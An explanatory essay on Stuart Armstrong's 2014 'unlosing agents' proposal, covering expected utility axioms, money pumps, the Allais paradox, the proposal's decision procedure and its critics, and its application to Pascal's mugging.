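# Unlosing agents: Stuart Armstrong's proposal for avoiding money pumps without a fixed utility function

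## Why are rational agents expected to maximise expected utility?

An unlosing agent is a hypothetical decision-maker that starts with muddled preferences, remembers its past choices, and refuses any new choice that would combine with them to produce a pointless loss. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the idea in July 2014 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The idea belongs to decision theory, which studies how an agent (a person, firm or machine) should choose when it is unsure what will follow. The standard view in that field is that a rational agent maximises expected utility. One popular defence of this view is that anyone who does otherwise can end up paying money and getting nothing in return. Armstrong accepted most of that defence but thought many people drew the wrong lesson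 from it.

### Lotteries, utility and the four axioms

Decision theorists call any option a "lottery" if it has a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is a train journey with a 10% chance of a delay. Even a sure thing counts, as a lottery with a single outcome. Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to the agent. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

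EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example. Someone can choose between £100 for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of £1,000 and an 80% chance of nothing. The lottery pays £200 on average. But suppose her utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000, because the first hundred pounds matter more to her than later hundreds. Then the lottery has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, while the certain £100 has a utility of 1, so she takes the £100. A cautious person can therefore maximise expected utility without maximising expected money.

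In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from an agent's preferences, provided that the preferences obey four axioms. Below, L ≿ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M that it strictly prefers L to M, and L ∼ M that it is indifferent between them. The expression pL + (1−p)N stands for a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.

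| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | L ≿ M or M ≿ L |
| Transitivity | An agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N | If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N |
| Continuity | If M lies between L and N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then pL + (1−p)N ∼ M for some p between 0 and 1 |
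| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves the preference between them unchanged | L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≿ pM + (1−p)N, for every N and every p between 0 and 1 |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u for which L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature on different scales.

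Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, shows how to measure utility. Suppose a person prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit. We offer her either a banana for sure or a gamble between an apple and a citrus fruit, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the banana and the gamble. If that happens at a 75% chance of the apple, bananas sit three quarters of the way up her scale from citrus fruit to apples. Because the utilities are derived from her preferences, Stefánsson writes that an agent can be "represented as" maximising expected utility. The utilities describe the agent's preferences without claiming to correspond to anything the agent recognises.

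None of this gives anyone a reason to obey the axioms, and some of the axioms seem doubtful. Many people feel that no chance of winning £10 is worth any risk of death, which violates the continuity axiom, though Stefánsson points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a £10 note. The game theorist Robert Aumann doubted in 1962 that rationality demands a definite preference between every pair of lotteries, including lotteries the agent will never face. Money pumps are supposed to provide a reason to obey the axioms.

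### Paying to go round in circles

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off than if it had not traded. Suppose a traveller prefers being in Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose. Each taxi ride costs $1, and she thinks each of these moves is well worth the fare. She starts in San Francisco and pays $1 to go to Oakland, $1 to go to San Jose, and $1 to return to San Francisco. She is back where she began with $3 less, and since she still prefers Oakland, she is willing to pay for the same loop again.

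No utility function fits these preferences. Such a function would need u(Oakland) > u(San Francisco), u(San Jose) > u(Oakland) and u(San Francisco) > u(San Jose), which together imply that u(San Francisco) is greater than itself.

The money-pump argument is older than the taxi example. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) traces the first example to a 1955 paper about a job candidate with cyclic preferences over three contracts, and the term "money pump" to 1965. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro brought the argument to artificial intelligence in a talk in March 2008. He argued that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or else it is open to losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own values (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009). His example used Memphis, New York and Chicago. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, changed the cities to ones in California,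 and Armstrong quoted that version.

The simple pump only works on an agent that treats every choice as its last. A traveller who foresees the later offers can avoid it, as Schwarz shows by reasoning backwards from the last one. Suppose she knows that there will be exactly three rides. Once in San Jose, she would take the last ride to San Francisco. Accepting the second ride from Oakland would therefore lead her to San Francisco, which she likes less than Oakland, so she would decline it. Knowing this, she takes the first ride and stops in Oakland, having paid $1 to reach a city she prefers to the one she left.

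But she still loses money under a different series of offers. In Schwarz's revised version, adapted to the taxi example, the traveller is in San Francisco and can pay $1 now to stay there with no further offers. If she doesn't pay, she can go to San Jose for good. If she turns that down too, she makes a final choice between San Francisco and Oakland, and she would pick Oakland. She prefers San Jose to Oakland, so at the second offer she would go to San Jose. Her first choice is then effectively between San Jose and San Francisco minus a dollar, and she pays the dollar. She could have stayed in San Francisco for free by turning down the first two offers and then choosing it at the end.

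### The Allais choices and the two-cent switch

Violations of independence are less blatant than cycles, and plenty of sensible people commit them. The economist Maurice Allais published the classic case in 1953. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Allais Paradox*, uses slightly altered numbers:

- 1A: $24,000 for certain. 1B: a 33/34 chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing.
- 2A: a 34% chance of $24,000, otherwise nothing. 2B: a 33% chance of $27,000, otherwise nothing.

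Most people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. But 2A is just a 34% chance of playing 1A, and 2B is a 34% chance of playing 1B, since 0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33. (Yudkowsky loosely calls the 34% a one-third chance.) By independence, anyone who prefers 1A to 1B should also prefer 2A to 2B.

Even if extra money matters less to the rich, an expected utility maximiser can't prefer both 1A and 2B. Preferring 1A requires u($24,000) > (33/34)·u($27,000) + (1/34)·u($0). Multiplying both sides by 0.34 and adding 0.66·u($0) to each shows that 2A has a higher expected utility than 2B, whatever the function u is.

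To turn this into a pump, Yudkowsky imagines a game with a switch that starts at A. At noon he rolls a hundred-sided die, and if it shows more than 34, the game ends with no prize. Otherwise he checks the switch at 12:05. If it is set to A, he pays the player $24,000. If it is set to B, he rolls a 34-sided die and pays her $27,000 unless it shows 34. The player will pay a penny to act on each of her preferences. Before noon she faces the second pair of options, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. When the first die comes up 12, she faces the first pair, so she pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

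The calculation is correct, but the player loses two cents only 34% of the time. The other 66% of the time, the game ends at noon and she loses one cent for a switch that had no effect. Her average loss is 1.34 cents, and whatever the die roll, she does worse than if she had left the switch alone.

Allais himself rejected the axiom, and some philosophers still do. Others keep the axiom and redescribe the outcomes. On their view, someone who passes up a certain $24,000 and wins nothing also suffers a sharp disappointment, so the zeros in the two pairs are different outcomes. This restores consistency, but almost any behaviour fits some utility function if the outcomes are described finely enough. In the discussion of *Zut Allais!* (2008), Yudkowsky argued against giving certainty any special weight. He said that a step from 33% to 34% has to count for as much as a step from 99% to 100%, because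 otherwise news about a die roll will flip the agent's preferences and expose it to the money pump.

A reader of the first post argued more simply that someone who knows she will pay to move the switch back after noon has no reason to pay to move it before noon.

### Which axiom guards against which pump

*Money pumping* (Armstrong 2009) distinguishes strong from weak money pumps. In a strong money pump, such as the taxi rides, both parties return to exactly the holdings they started with and no lottery has come due, so the trader can repeat the pump immediately until the agent has no cash left. In a weak money pump, such as the Allais switch, the agent returns to the situation it would have been in without any trades, but a lottery may have come due in the meantime, so the trader collects only once per set-up.

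Armstrong assumed preferences that are complete, continuous and consistent (they don't reverse when someone rewords the options). An agent with such preferences is immune to strong pumps if and only if its preferences are transitive. The proof is that the trades of a strong pump, taken in order, form a chain of preferences that leads from a holding back to itself and includes at least one strict preference. Transitive preferences can't contain such a chain.

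If the preferences are also transitive, the agent is immune to weak pumps if and only if they obey independence. For this proof, Armstrong restated independence to say that an agent that prefers pA + (1−p)C to pB + (1−p)D must prefer A to B or C to D. If an agent violates this, a trader can find it holding the second gamble and offer a binding contract to swap B for A, or D for C, after the draw. The agent accepts because it prefers the first gamble as a whole. After the draw it holds A or C, which it likes no better than what it gave up, so it agrees to swap back. If the agent obeys the axiom, every trade it strictly prefers leaves it better off after at least one result of the draw, and after that result the trader can't get it back to what it gave up through trades it would accept.

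These results don't support all four axioms equally. Both proofs assume completeness, and it is still disputed whether an agent with incomplete preferences can also be exploited. Armstrong later added that the money pump against agents who violate independence works without continuity, and Gustafsson found only something close to a money pump in favour of continuity itself. The weak money pump is also less of a threat in practice, because it requires a new lottery each time and a trader who is present both before and after the draw.

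Armstrong ended with a caveat that is important for his later work. An agent that violates independence can anticipate a money pump and compensate by balancing its present lotteries against future ones. In those situations it behaves as if it followed independence, even though its individual preferences violate it.

### Having a utility function, and acting as if one had it

Armstrong's 2014 proposal starts from the same gap between preferences and behaviour. He defined a pointless loss as one that brings no benefit and no possibility of benefit. He accepted that if an agent does not lose pointlessly, its decisions are equivalent to those of an agent with a utility function. But he rejected the view, which he thought many people held, that an agent without a utility function will lose pointlessly.

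The traveller can act on either belief. If she holds the first, she assigns each city a number and goes to the one with the highest. If she holds the second, she can take the taxi to Oakland and then to San Jose, feel tempted by San Francisco, remember that she has just come from there, and stay where she is. She has then spent $2 without going in a circle. If those three rides were the only ones on offer, she chose as if she had a utility function that ranked San Jose first, Oakland second and San Francisco last. She never wrote down such a function, but an observer could work one out afterwards from her choices.

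She could also have noticed the cycle at the start and stayed in San Francisco, and a utility function that ranks San Francisco highest would fit that choice. If she had started in Oakland and stopped before closing the loop, she would have ended up in San Francisco rather than San Jose. It seems odd that where she happens to start should decide where she ends up. Armstrong replied that writing the utility function first is just as arbitrary. Her preferences form a loop, so they can't determine where to cut it, and whoever assigns the utilities in advance must also rely on something outside those preferences, perhaps a passing mood.

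The theorem shows that a suitable u exists when the preferences have the right pattern. It doesn't show whether the agent consulted u or when the pattern formed, so it doesn't support the claim that an agent must start with a utility function. Omohundro did think that advanced AI systems would want to represent their utility functions explicitly, because a system that rewrites its own code might change its goals by accident if it had never made them clear. That may be a good reason to write a function down, but it is unrelated to the taxi and switch examples.

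A short record of choices is also consistent with countless utility functions. The traveller's rides establish little beyond the order of three cities, so functions that fit those rides can still disagree about Berkeley, or about a coin toss between Oakland and San Jose. An unlosing agent uses this freedom to settle each new choice when it arises, making sure that at least one utility function still fits everything it has done.

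## How does an unlosing agent choose, and does it really avoid losing?

Some readers of Armstrong's July 2014 proposal doubted that an agent could settle its preferences one choice at a time without ever losing pointlessly. On 2 August, Armstrong (2014) replied in *Model of unlosing agents* with a decision procedure and a proof of a few lines. He meant only to show that such an agent is possible, and he advised against building one this way.

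### The procedure and the proof

The model has three parts:

- D is the set of decisions the agent has already made.
- U is the set of utility functions compatible with D. A function u is compatible if an expected utility maximiser with u would have made the same decisions.
- P is a "better than" relation on outcomes. It holds the agent's original preferences, and it may contain cycles, gaps and violations of independence.

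At first D is empty, so every utility function is compatible and U is infinitely large. The agent then handles each new decision in three steps:

1. It discards every option that would leave U empty.
2. From the remaining options, it takes the one that conflicts least with P. Armstrong left the measure of conflict open, but suggested counting how much work it would take to remove the cycles and other faults from P.
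3. It makes the choice, adds it to D, removes from U every function that the choice contradicts, and revises P to match.

Step 1 can never discard every option. For any function u still in U, some option on the menu has the highest expected utility, and if the agent takes that option, u stays in U. So U never becomes empty. By definition, a maximiser of any function left in U would have made the same decisions. The agent has therefore behaved exactly like an expected utility maximiser, although nobody could have said in advance which one.

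The proof still holds if P has gaps. If the agent has no view about two outcomes, it can pick either, and that choice constrains later ones. But if U is limited to a narrower class of functions, the proof can fail for an endless series of decisions. Suppose every function in U adds the value of a city to the number of dollars the traveller has. She pays $1 to be in Oakland rather than San Francisco, then $2 on another day, then $3, and so on forever. At every stage some function in U fits her choices so far, but none fits the whole series, because being in Oakland rather than San Francisco would have to be worth more than any sum of money.

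### The taxi rides again

The procedure is easiest to follow with the taxi example. Suppose again that the traveller's utility is the value of the city she is in, v, plus the number of dollars she has. She has the same circular preferences and faces the same $1 fares as before, and she starts in San Francisco with no past decisions.

If she takes the first ride, the only functions left in U are those that value Oakland at least a dollar above San Francisco:

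v(Oakland) − v(San Francisco) ≥ 1

The second ride adds a similar condition:

v(San Jose) − v(Oakland) ≥ 1

Together these imply that v(San Jose) − v(San Francisco) ≥ 2. The third ride would require v(San Francisco) − v(San Jose) ≥ 1, and no function can satisfy both conditions. The agent therefore discards the third ride at step 1, before it consults P, and stays in San Jose. It would go back to San Francisco only if a trader paid it at least $2.

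The starting city determines where she stops:

| Start | Rides she takes | What the rides imply | Final city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | Oakland, then San Jose | v(San Jose) − v(San Francisco) ≥ 2 | San Jose |
| Oakland | San Jose, then San Francisco | v(San Francisco) − v(Oakland) ≥ 2 | San Francisco |
| San Jose | San Francisco, then Oakland | v(Oakland) − v(San Jose) ≥ 2 | Oakland |

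In every row she pays $2 and ends up in a city she originally ranked below the one she left. The model doesn't count this as a loss, because there is some utility function for which the trip was worth the money. Longer cycles cost her more, so with a hundred cities in a circle she would pay $99 before the rule stopped her. The rule keeps her from paying forever, but she can still pay for just under a full lap of any one cycle.

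### Which utility functions count

Taken literally, the proof guarantees almost nothing, because U starts with every utility function in it, including a constant function, which gives every outcome the same number. In *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a survey of how economists infer utility functions from people's purchases, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out that a constant function fits any set of purchases. If all outcomes are equally good, no choice is a mistake, so with this function in U, step 1 would never discard anything. The proof would still hold even though the traveller could ride in circles until her money ran out.

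Economists deal with this by requiring that more is better, which makes it possible for the data to fail the test. For example, no increasing utility function fits a shopper who buys one basket when a second is strictly cheaper, and later buys the second when the first is strictly cheaper. A theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967 shows that if a finite set of purchases contains no cycles of this kind, some increasing utility function fits it.

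The same condition fixes the taxi example. Suppose an outcome consists only of a city and an amount of cash, and utility always rises with cash. A full loop would then require San Francisco with $3 less to be at least as good as San Francisco with the $3, which is impossible. The argument holds even if utility isn't city value plus dollars.

The agent also doesn't have to list the functions in U. Armstrong thought that listing them would go against the spirit of the idea. For purchases, Dziewulski and colleagues note that a linear program, a routine calculation, can check for cycles. The traveller can do something similar by adding up the inequalities around each loop.

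Armstrong did want to exclude some stranger functions from U. His example was a person who likes losing money to people called Rob at a particular second on alternate Wednesdays, if the stock market is up. He suggested starting with categories that people naturally express preferences between, and called this an implementation detail.

The choice of which utility functions to allow seems important. A function that increases with cash and adds two points for every taxi ride is still consistent with travelling the full loop, and some travellers may enjoy taxis. To exclude that function, the designer has to decide beforehand that rides are only a means of getting somewhere. So the agent can start without a complete utility function, but only after someone has decided what counts as a loss.

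### Losses that no single history reveals

Even with a sensible U, the proof only covers decisions the agent actually made. Armstrong told Alex Mennen, a LessWrong commenter, that an unlosing agent is equivalent to an expected utility maximiser whose utility function isn't fixed in advance. Mennen objected that an agent that might end up with either of two utility functions isn't an expected utility maximiser. Suppose u ranks X above Y, and v ranks Y above X. In one situation the agent chooses between X and Y. In another it chooses between a coin toss for X or Z and a coin toss for Y or Z. If it would settle on u in the first situation and v in the second, it violates independence. Yet in either situation the agent makes only one decision, and some utility function fits that decision.

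A violation like this can cost money. Suppose a die roll gives a one-third chance of the first situation and a two-thirds chance of the second. The agent gets Y in the first and the toss for X or Z in the second, unless it pays a dollar to change. If it pays whichever situation arises, it has a one-third chance each of X, Y and Z, and is certain to be a dollar poorer. Without paying, it would have had the same chances and kept the dollar.

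Armstrong replied by comparing the agent's situation to value loading, in which an AI takes its values from its programmers. If the programmer says "cake", the AI values cake, and if the programmer says "death", it values death. We can describe that AI as choosing between two utility functions, or we can give it a single function that treats the programmer's word as part of the outcome.

The comparison works well for programmers, because what they say is evidence about what the AI should value, while a die roll isn't. We could still write a function that assigns X a different value depending on the roll, but redescribing outcomes this finely makes almost any behaviour look consistent.

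Mennen also noted that an agent with cyclic preferences, before it has any history, would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Armstrong asked why that should matter. He thought it unclear whether the axioms should apply to every possible decision or only to those the agent faces, and he saw no reason for an agent to form a preference between two outcomes it knows to be impossible.

That is a fair point about impossible outcomes, but a commenter who goes by the name Unnamed found a case in which all the outcomes are possible. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and each step is worth at least $1 to it. There are three options:

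- Option 1: the agent receives A, B or C at random.
- Option 2: the agent receives A, B or C at random, and can then pay $1 to switch from A to C, from C to B, or from B to A. After that it can pay $1 to switch once more.
- Option 3: the agent loses $2 and receives A, B or C at random.

Under option 2, an agent that draws A pays for C and then for B. One that draws B pays for A and then for C, and one that draws C pays for B and then for A. The draws are equally likely, so the agent still ends up with a random outcome and is $2 poorer. It has turned option 2 into option 3, although it could have had option 1 by declining to switch. The memory rule doesn't prevent this loss, because only a third switch would close the loop and nobody offers one.

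Armstrong replied that if the agent could choose directly between options 1 and 3, it would take option 1, since every utility function it might adopt favours keeping the $2. This is true, but the agent never faces that choice. An agent that foresaw its own switching might pay up to $2 to avoid option 2, which would also waste money. Armstrong denied that the example was technically a Dutch book, but he accepted that some ways of breaking a cycle are strictly better than others and called the example "a good argument to break circles early, rather than late".

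The agent can save money by ranking the options before the draw. Suppose it ranks A first, B second and C third, keeping the gaps of at least $1. If it draws A, it stays there. If it draws B, it pays $1 for A, and if it draws C, it pays $2 to reach A through B. It always ends up with A and pays $1 on average. Mennen responded that an agent that breaks its cycles at the start would simply satisfy the axioms.

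### Choosing a whole policy at once

In 2015 Armstrong returned to the question of timing in *Closest stable alternative preferences*, where he described two ways an idealised agent could avoid money pumps. The unlosing agent changes course when it is about to lose. The alternative is an agent that makes an "ultra-choice" at the start. It compares all complete policies, each specifying a response to every possible input, and picks one by its expected consequences. Since it chooses only once, no later choice can form a loop with the first.

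The ultra-choice deals with Unnamed's example. "Never switch" and "always switch twice" lead to the same random outcome, but the first costs $2 less, so the agent can rule out the second. It still has to choose arbitrarily among "always end with A", "always end with B" and "always end with C". Each costs $1 on average, and an agent with cyclic preferences may well rank these policies in a circle too. Once it has picked one, nobody can charge it for changing its mind.

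An agent that makes an ultra-choice usually ends up looking like an expected utility maximiser, but Armstrong later described an exception in *Agents that don't become maximisers*. His agent wants the expected value of some quantity to lie between 4 and 6. Three actions produce 0, 5 and 10. Someone removes one action at random, and the agent picks from the other two.

If it picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, its average is (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is what it wants. The opposite cycle also gives 5. The other six policies contain no cycle, and each gives an average below 4 or above 6. So this agent has to choose in a cycle to get what it wants. Most of us don't aim for a middling average, but the example shows that Mennen's conclusion doesn't hold for every possible goal.

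Real agents can't do either of these things perfectly, because they are unlikely to store and check every past decision and can't foresee everything they will face. *Closest stable alternative preferences* suggests that they might make a rough ultra-choice, or keep a record of past decisions until it becomes unwieldy and then replace it with a simple utility function that fits it. Armstrong expected different limits on memory, computing power and foresight to lead to different final preferences. An agent that makes one decision is under no pressure to resemble an expected utility maximiser, while one that makes trillions of related decisions is under a lot of pressure to do so.

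In his July proposal, Armstrong had already listed practical differences between unlosing agents and expected utility maximisers. An unlosing agent needs more memory and may be slower, because it has to review its past. An expected utility maximiser is easier to predict if its utility function is simple, and probably also over very long periods. If the function is hard to understand, the unlosing agent may be easier to predict. Armstrong also expected the unlosing agent to degrade more gracefully, meaning that a small change to it should affect its decisions less than a similar change to a maximiser would.

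Armstrong thought an unlosing agent would cope better with moral uncertainty, but that its final values would depend more on circumstances. A designer can do the hard work of writing the perfect utility function first, or give the agent flawed preferences and let it sort them out later. The more complicated the perfect function would be, the more he favored the second approach. These were informed guesses, and he had no working system to test them on.

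### Consistency while the right values are unknown

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong contributor, objected to the aim of being unlosing. In his view, rationality is about winning, and an agent wins by finding the right utility function and maximising it. He saw inconsistent choices as a sign that something has gone wrong, but thought that an agent that puts consistency with its past above everything else is unlikely to arrive at the right values, and so avoids only the appearance of losing.

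People also do this, sometimes with terrible consequences. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) models agents who adapt their preferences to justify what they have already done. One of its examples is the Troubles in Northern Ireland, when some people refused to give up because that would mean admitting that the dead had died for nothing.

The traveller who stays in San Jose is in a milder version of the same position. She can respond to new facts. If San Jose floods, she can leave without contradicting herself, because a flooded San Jose is a different outcome from the one she paid for. But if she only comes to think that she overrated the city, she has to stay under the rule, because her first two rides removed every utility function that ranks San Francisco above San Jose, and one of those may have been the right one.

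Armstrong answered that we don't currently know the right utility function, but an agent has to make decisions in the meantime. He thought the first AIs might well be in that situation. An unlosing agent can at least avoid exploitation while its values are still forming. He had in mind an AI working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

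Wei Dai didn't see how an unlosing agent would fit together with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), since each would produce its own utility function and the two would match only by coincidence. Dai also asked why an unlosing agent that was in control first would hand over control to CEV. Armstrong replied that the result of CEV also depends on the path taken to it. Before anyone can run CEV, people must decide what counts as a human utility function, how to measure the strength of an opinion, how to resolve conflicts within one person, and how to combine different people's preferences. An unlosing agent could make some of these decisions for us, which might help if we are better at saying how to resolve such questions than at resolving them ourselves.

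That reply shows that CEV has a similar weakness, but not why a series of early choices would lead to good values. When Unnamed raised path dependence separately, Armstrong agreed and said that extra criteria could make the result unique. Someone would have to choose those criteria, which is part of the work that the unlosing agent was supposed to postpone.

Wei Dai also asked for a proof-of-concept design, and what an unlosing agent would add to a value learner based on updateless decision theory. In that theory, which is Dai's own, an agent follows the policy that looked best in advance. Armstrong didn't give a design. He said the appeal of an unlosing agent was that its designers wouldn't have to express its values as a collection of explicit utility functions. The agent could start with some other system that gradually turns into a utility function as it receives more morally relevant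 data.

He then conceded that a strict unlosing rule might be too demanding for a value learner, because it could lock in early decisions. He now found a "mainly unlosing" agent more interesting and potentially safer. In the taxi example, such an agent could take the third ride after learning that San Francisco had been the right place to be. It would have spent $3 to end up where it started, which is the loss the original rule prevents. But a strictly unlosing agent would stay in the wrong city for good, and $3 seems a small price for correcting a mistake about values.

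## Can an unlosing agent refuse a threat with tiny odds and enormous stakes?

Armstrong thought an agent with unsettled preferences could also handle some puzzles about extreme stakes. His main example was Pascal's mugging, a demand backed by a threat so large that it dominates the expected-value calculation despite its tiny probability. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our (supposedly simulated) world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Here 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27 (about 7.6 trillion), 3^^^3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

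The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if every death counts equally, ordinary disbelief isn't enough to justify refusing. Yudkowsky suggested a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability still gives roughly 3^^^^3.

Yudkowsky worried about an AI that judges hypotheses by Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Because 3^^^^3 can be written in a few symbols, the threatened harm can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. A person would dismiss the stranger, but a program would follow the calculation. Yudkowsky wouldn't have paid either, though he admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

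The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. The mugging can work with finite stakes. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger assures Pascal that his powers are finite, and Pascal hands over his wallet anyway.

### Armstrong's two policies

Armstrong's argument assumes that the agent puts the odds of a genuine threat above 1 in 3^^^^3. It then has three steps:

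1. If the agent will face the demand 3^^^^3 times, and each threat is independent of the others, it should pay every time. Over so many cases the results average out, and the average favours paying.
2. If it will face the demand only a few thousand times, it can refuse every time. Almost certainly nothing bad will happen, and it keeps its money.
3. An agent that hasn't yet fixed its utility function can adopt either policy, depending on which situation it expects.

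The third step needs more than the basic unlosing procedure, which uses only past choices. Armstrong introduced the forward-thinking unlosing agent, which also uses the choices it expects to face to settle its preferences. It refuses every mugging if it expects a few thousand of them, but pays if it sees a significant risk of endless muggings. He thought similar designs might help with some problems in infinite ethics, where a decision also looks easy in some universes and troubling in others.

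In more traditional terms, Armstrong wrote, this agent maximises a utility function that is unbounded in universes with a high risk of 3^^^^3 or more muggings and bounded in all others. A bounded utility function limits how good or bad any outcome can be. He added that an agent that isn't perfectly unlosing could switch policies as it learns which kind of universe it is in, accepting some pointless loss in return for flexibility.

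Repetition by itself makes no difference to an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Suppose its utility adds up dollars and lives. A thousand muggings cost a thousand times as much to pay off as one, and paying prevents a thousand times as much expected harm, so if one is worth paying, all of them are. Repetition matters only to an agent that also cares how widely the possible results are spread around the average, and such an agent violates independence.

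### How many muggings are enough?

Armstrong had studied agents of this kind five years earlier, in *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009). He replaced independence with two weaker conditions. First, the agent isn't risk-loving, so it never prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average for certain. Second, the agent values a gamble at close to its average if the standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a result from the average) is small enough compared with that average.

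Now offer this agent n independent gambles, each with the same positive average β and a standard deviation below some limit K. Together they have an average of nβ. Their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to less than nK², so the combined standard deviation is below K√n. The spread as a share of the average is therefore less than

K√n / nβ = K / (β√n)

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With enough gambles, the whole bundle is worth nearly nβ to the agent. If it turned down more than a small fraction of them, it would give up more than it could gain in safety, so it has to accept almost all of them. Armstrong concluded that expected utility "sneaks in via aggregation" even without independence.

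Armstrong applied this to the mugger in *In conclusion* (November 2009). An agent that expects to meet the mugger 3^^^3 times has to use expected utility, but one that doesn't expect this need not. For rare, extreme gambles, he favoured penalising very large standard deviations. He gave much the same advice in the 2014 proposal.

What counts as "enough" depends on the odds. Suppose each threat independently has a one-in-a-trillion (10⁻¹²) chance of being genuine:

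| Muggings | Average number of genuine threats | Standard deviation | Chance that none is genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 3 in a billion | 0.00005 | 99.9999997% |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 100 trillion (10¹⁴) | 100 | 10 | Practically zero |

With 3,000 muggings, an agent that refuses them all has about a 3-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. With 100 trillion, about 100 threats are genuine, give or take 10, so refusing them all would almost certainly cause one. This supports both of Armstrong's policies.

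It also exposes a gap in his own example. For N muggings, each with a small probability p of being genuine, the standard deviation is about 1/√(Np) times the average. The number of people threatened cancels out. Armstrong required p to be greater than 1/N, with N equal to 3^^^^3. But if p is just above 1/N, the agent is in the middle row of the table. It can expect about one genuine threat and has a 37% chance of paying N times for nothing. The standard deviation is then as large as the average, so the theorem doesn't apply. For the standard deviation to fall to a tenth of the average, p has to be about 100/N. That condition is stronger than the one Armstrong stated, though anyone who finds the mugger even slightly credible will easily meet it.

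Even a long series of gambles can be far too short to make a win likely. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines Satan offering humanity the same bet every fifty years for a billion years. Each time humanity loses, everyone on Earth suffers for the next fifty years. If humanity ever wins, Satan will create an unimaginable number of happy planets. Even over 20 million bets, the chance of a single win is one in Graham's number, which is too large to write out. Maximising expected utility means accepting every bet, which almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture.

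The 2009 theorem also requires a utility function chosen in advance, which is awkward for unlosing agents because they are supposed to start without one. Armstrong revised the post to state this requirement after two readers pointed out that averages and standard deviations of utility make sense only once there is a utility function.

### Shared doubts, limited money and copycat muggers

One reader of the 2014 proposal objected that the muggings wouldn't be independent. If the agent is unsure of the odds and misjudges them in the first mugging, it probably misjudges them in all the others. In Yudkowsky's story, most of the improbability comes from a single question, which is whether we live in a simulation that an outsider can control.

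In the extreme case, there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that all the muggers are honest, and otherwise they are all frauds. The average number of genuine threats in 100 trillion muggings is still 100, but the standard deviation is now 100 million instead of 10, and the chance that at least one threat is genuine is still one in a trillion. The agent is therefore no more likely to ignore a genuine threat by refusing 100 trillion times than by refusing once, because repetition can't average away a doubt that all the cases share. Real doubts would be partly shared and partly separate, but this seems to me the most damaging objection to the first step.

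Paying 100 trillion muggers $5 each would cost $500 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output, and would take about three million years at one mugging per second. A commenter noted that $5 would matter very little to an agent rich enough to pay 3^^^^3 times, so it might as well pay even if it met the mugger only once.

The number of muggings may also depend on the agent's policy. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post warned that paying one mugger would attract others "once word gets around". These copycats would also make any given threat less likely to be genuine. If people know that an agent pays when muggings are frequent, they have a reason to make them frequent. Expectations about the agent can therefore be self-fulfilling, because it will meet many muggers if everyone expects it to pay and few if everyone expects it to refuse. When another reader raised the general problem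 of extortion, Armstrong replied that it was unsolved for expected utility maximisers too. That is fair, but his agent has the additional weakness that others can change its policy by changing how often they threaten it.

### Bounded and unbounded utility

Several readers thought it would be simpler to use a bounded utility function everywhere. Suppose no outcome can be more than a billion times as bad as losing $5. At odds of one in a trillion, the agent would then pay at most half a cent to prevent the worst possible outcome, so it would refuse the mugger without having to remember past choices or predict future ones. An agent with a very high bound would still pay, though.

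Unbounded utility has problems of its own. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first toss adds ½ × $2 = $1 to the expected value, the second adds ¼ × $4 = $1, and every further toss adds another $1, so the game has no finite expected value. If utility is unbounded, a similar game with prizes measured in utility is always possible.

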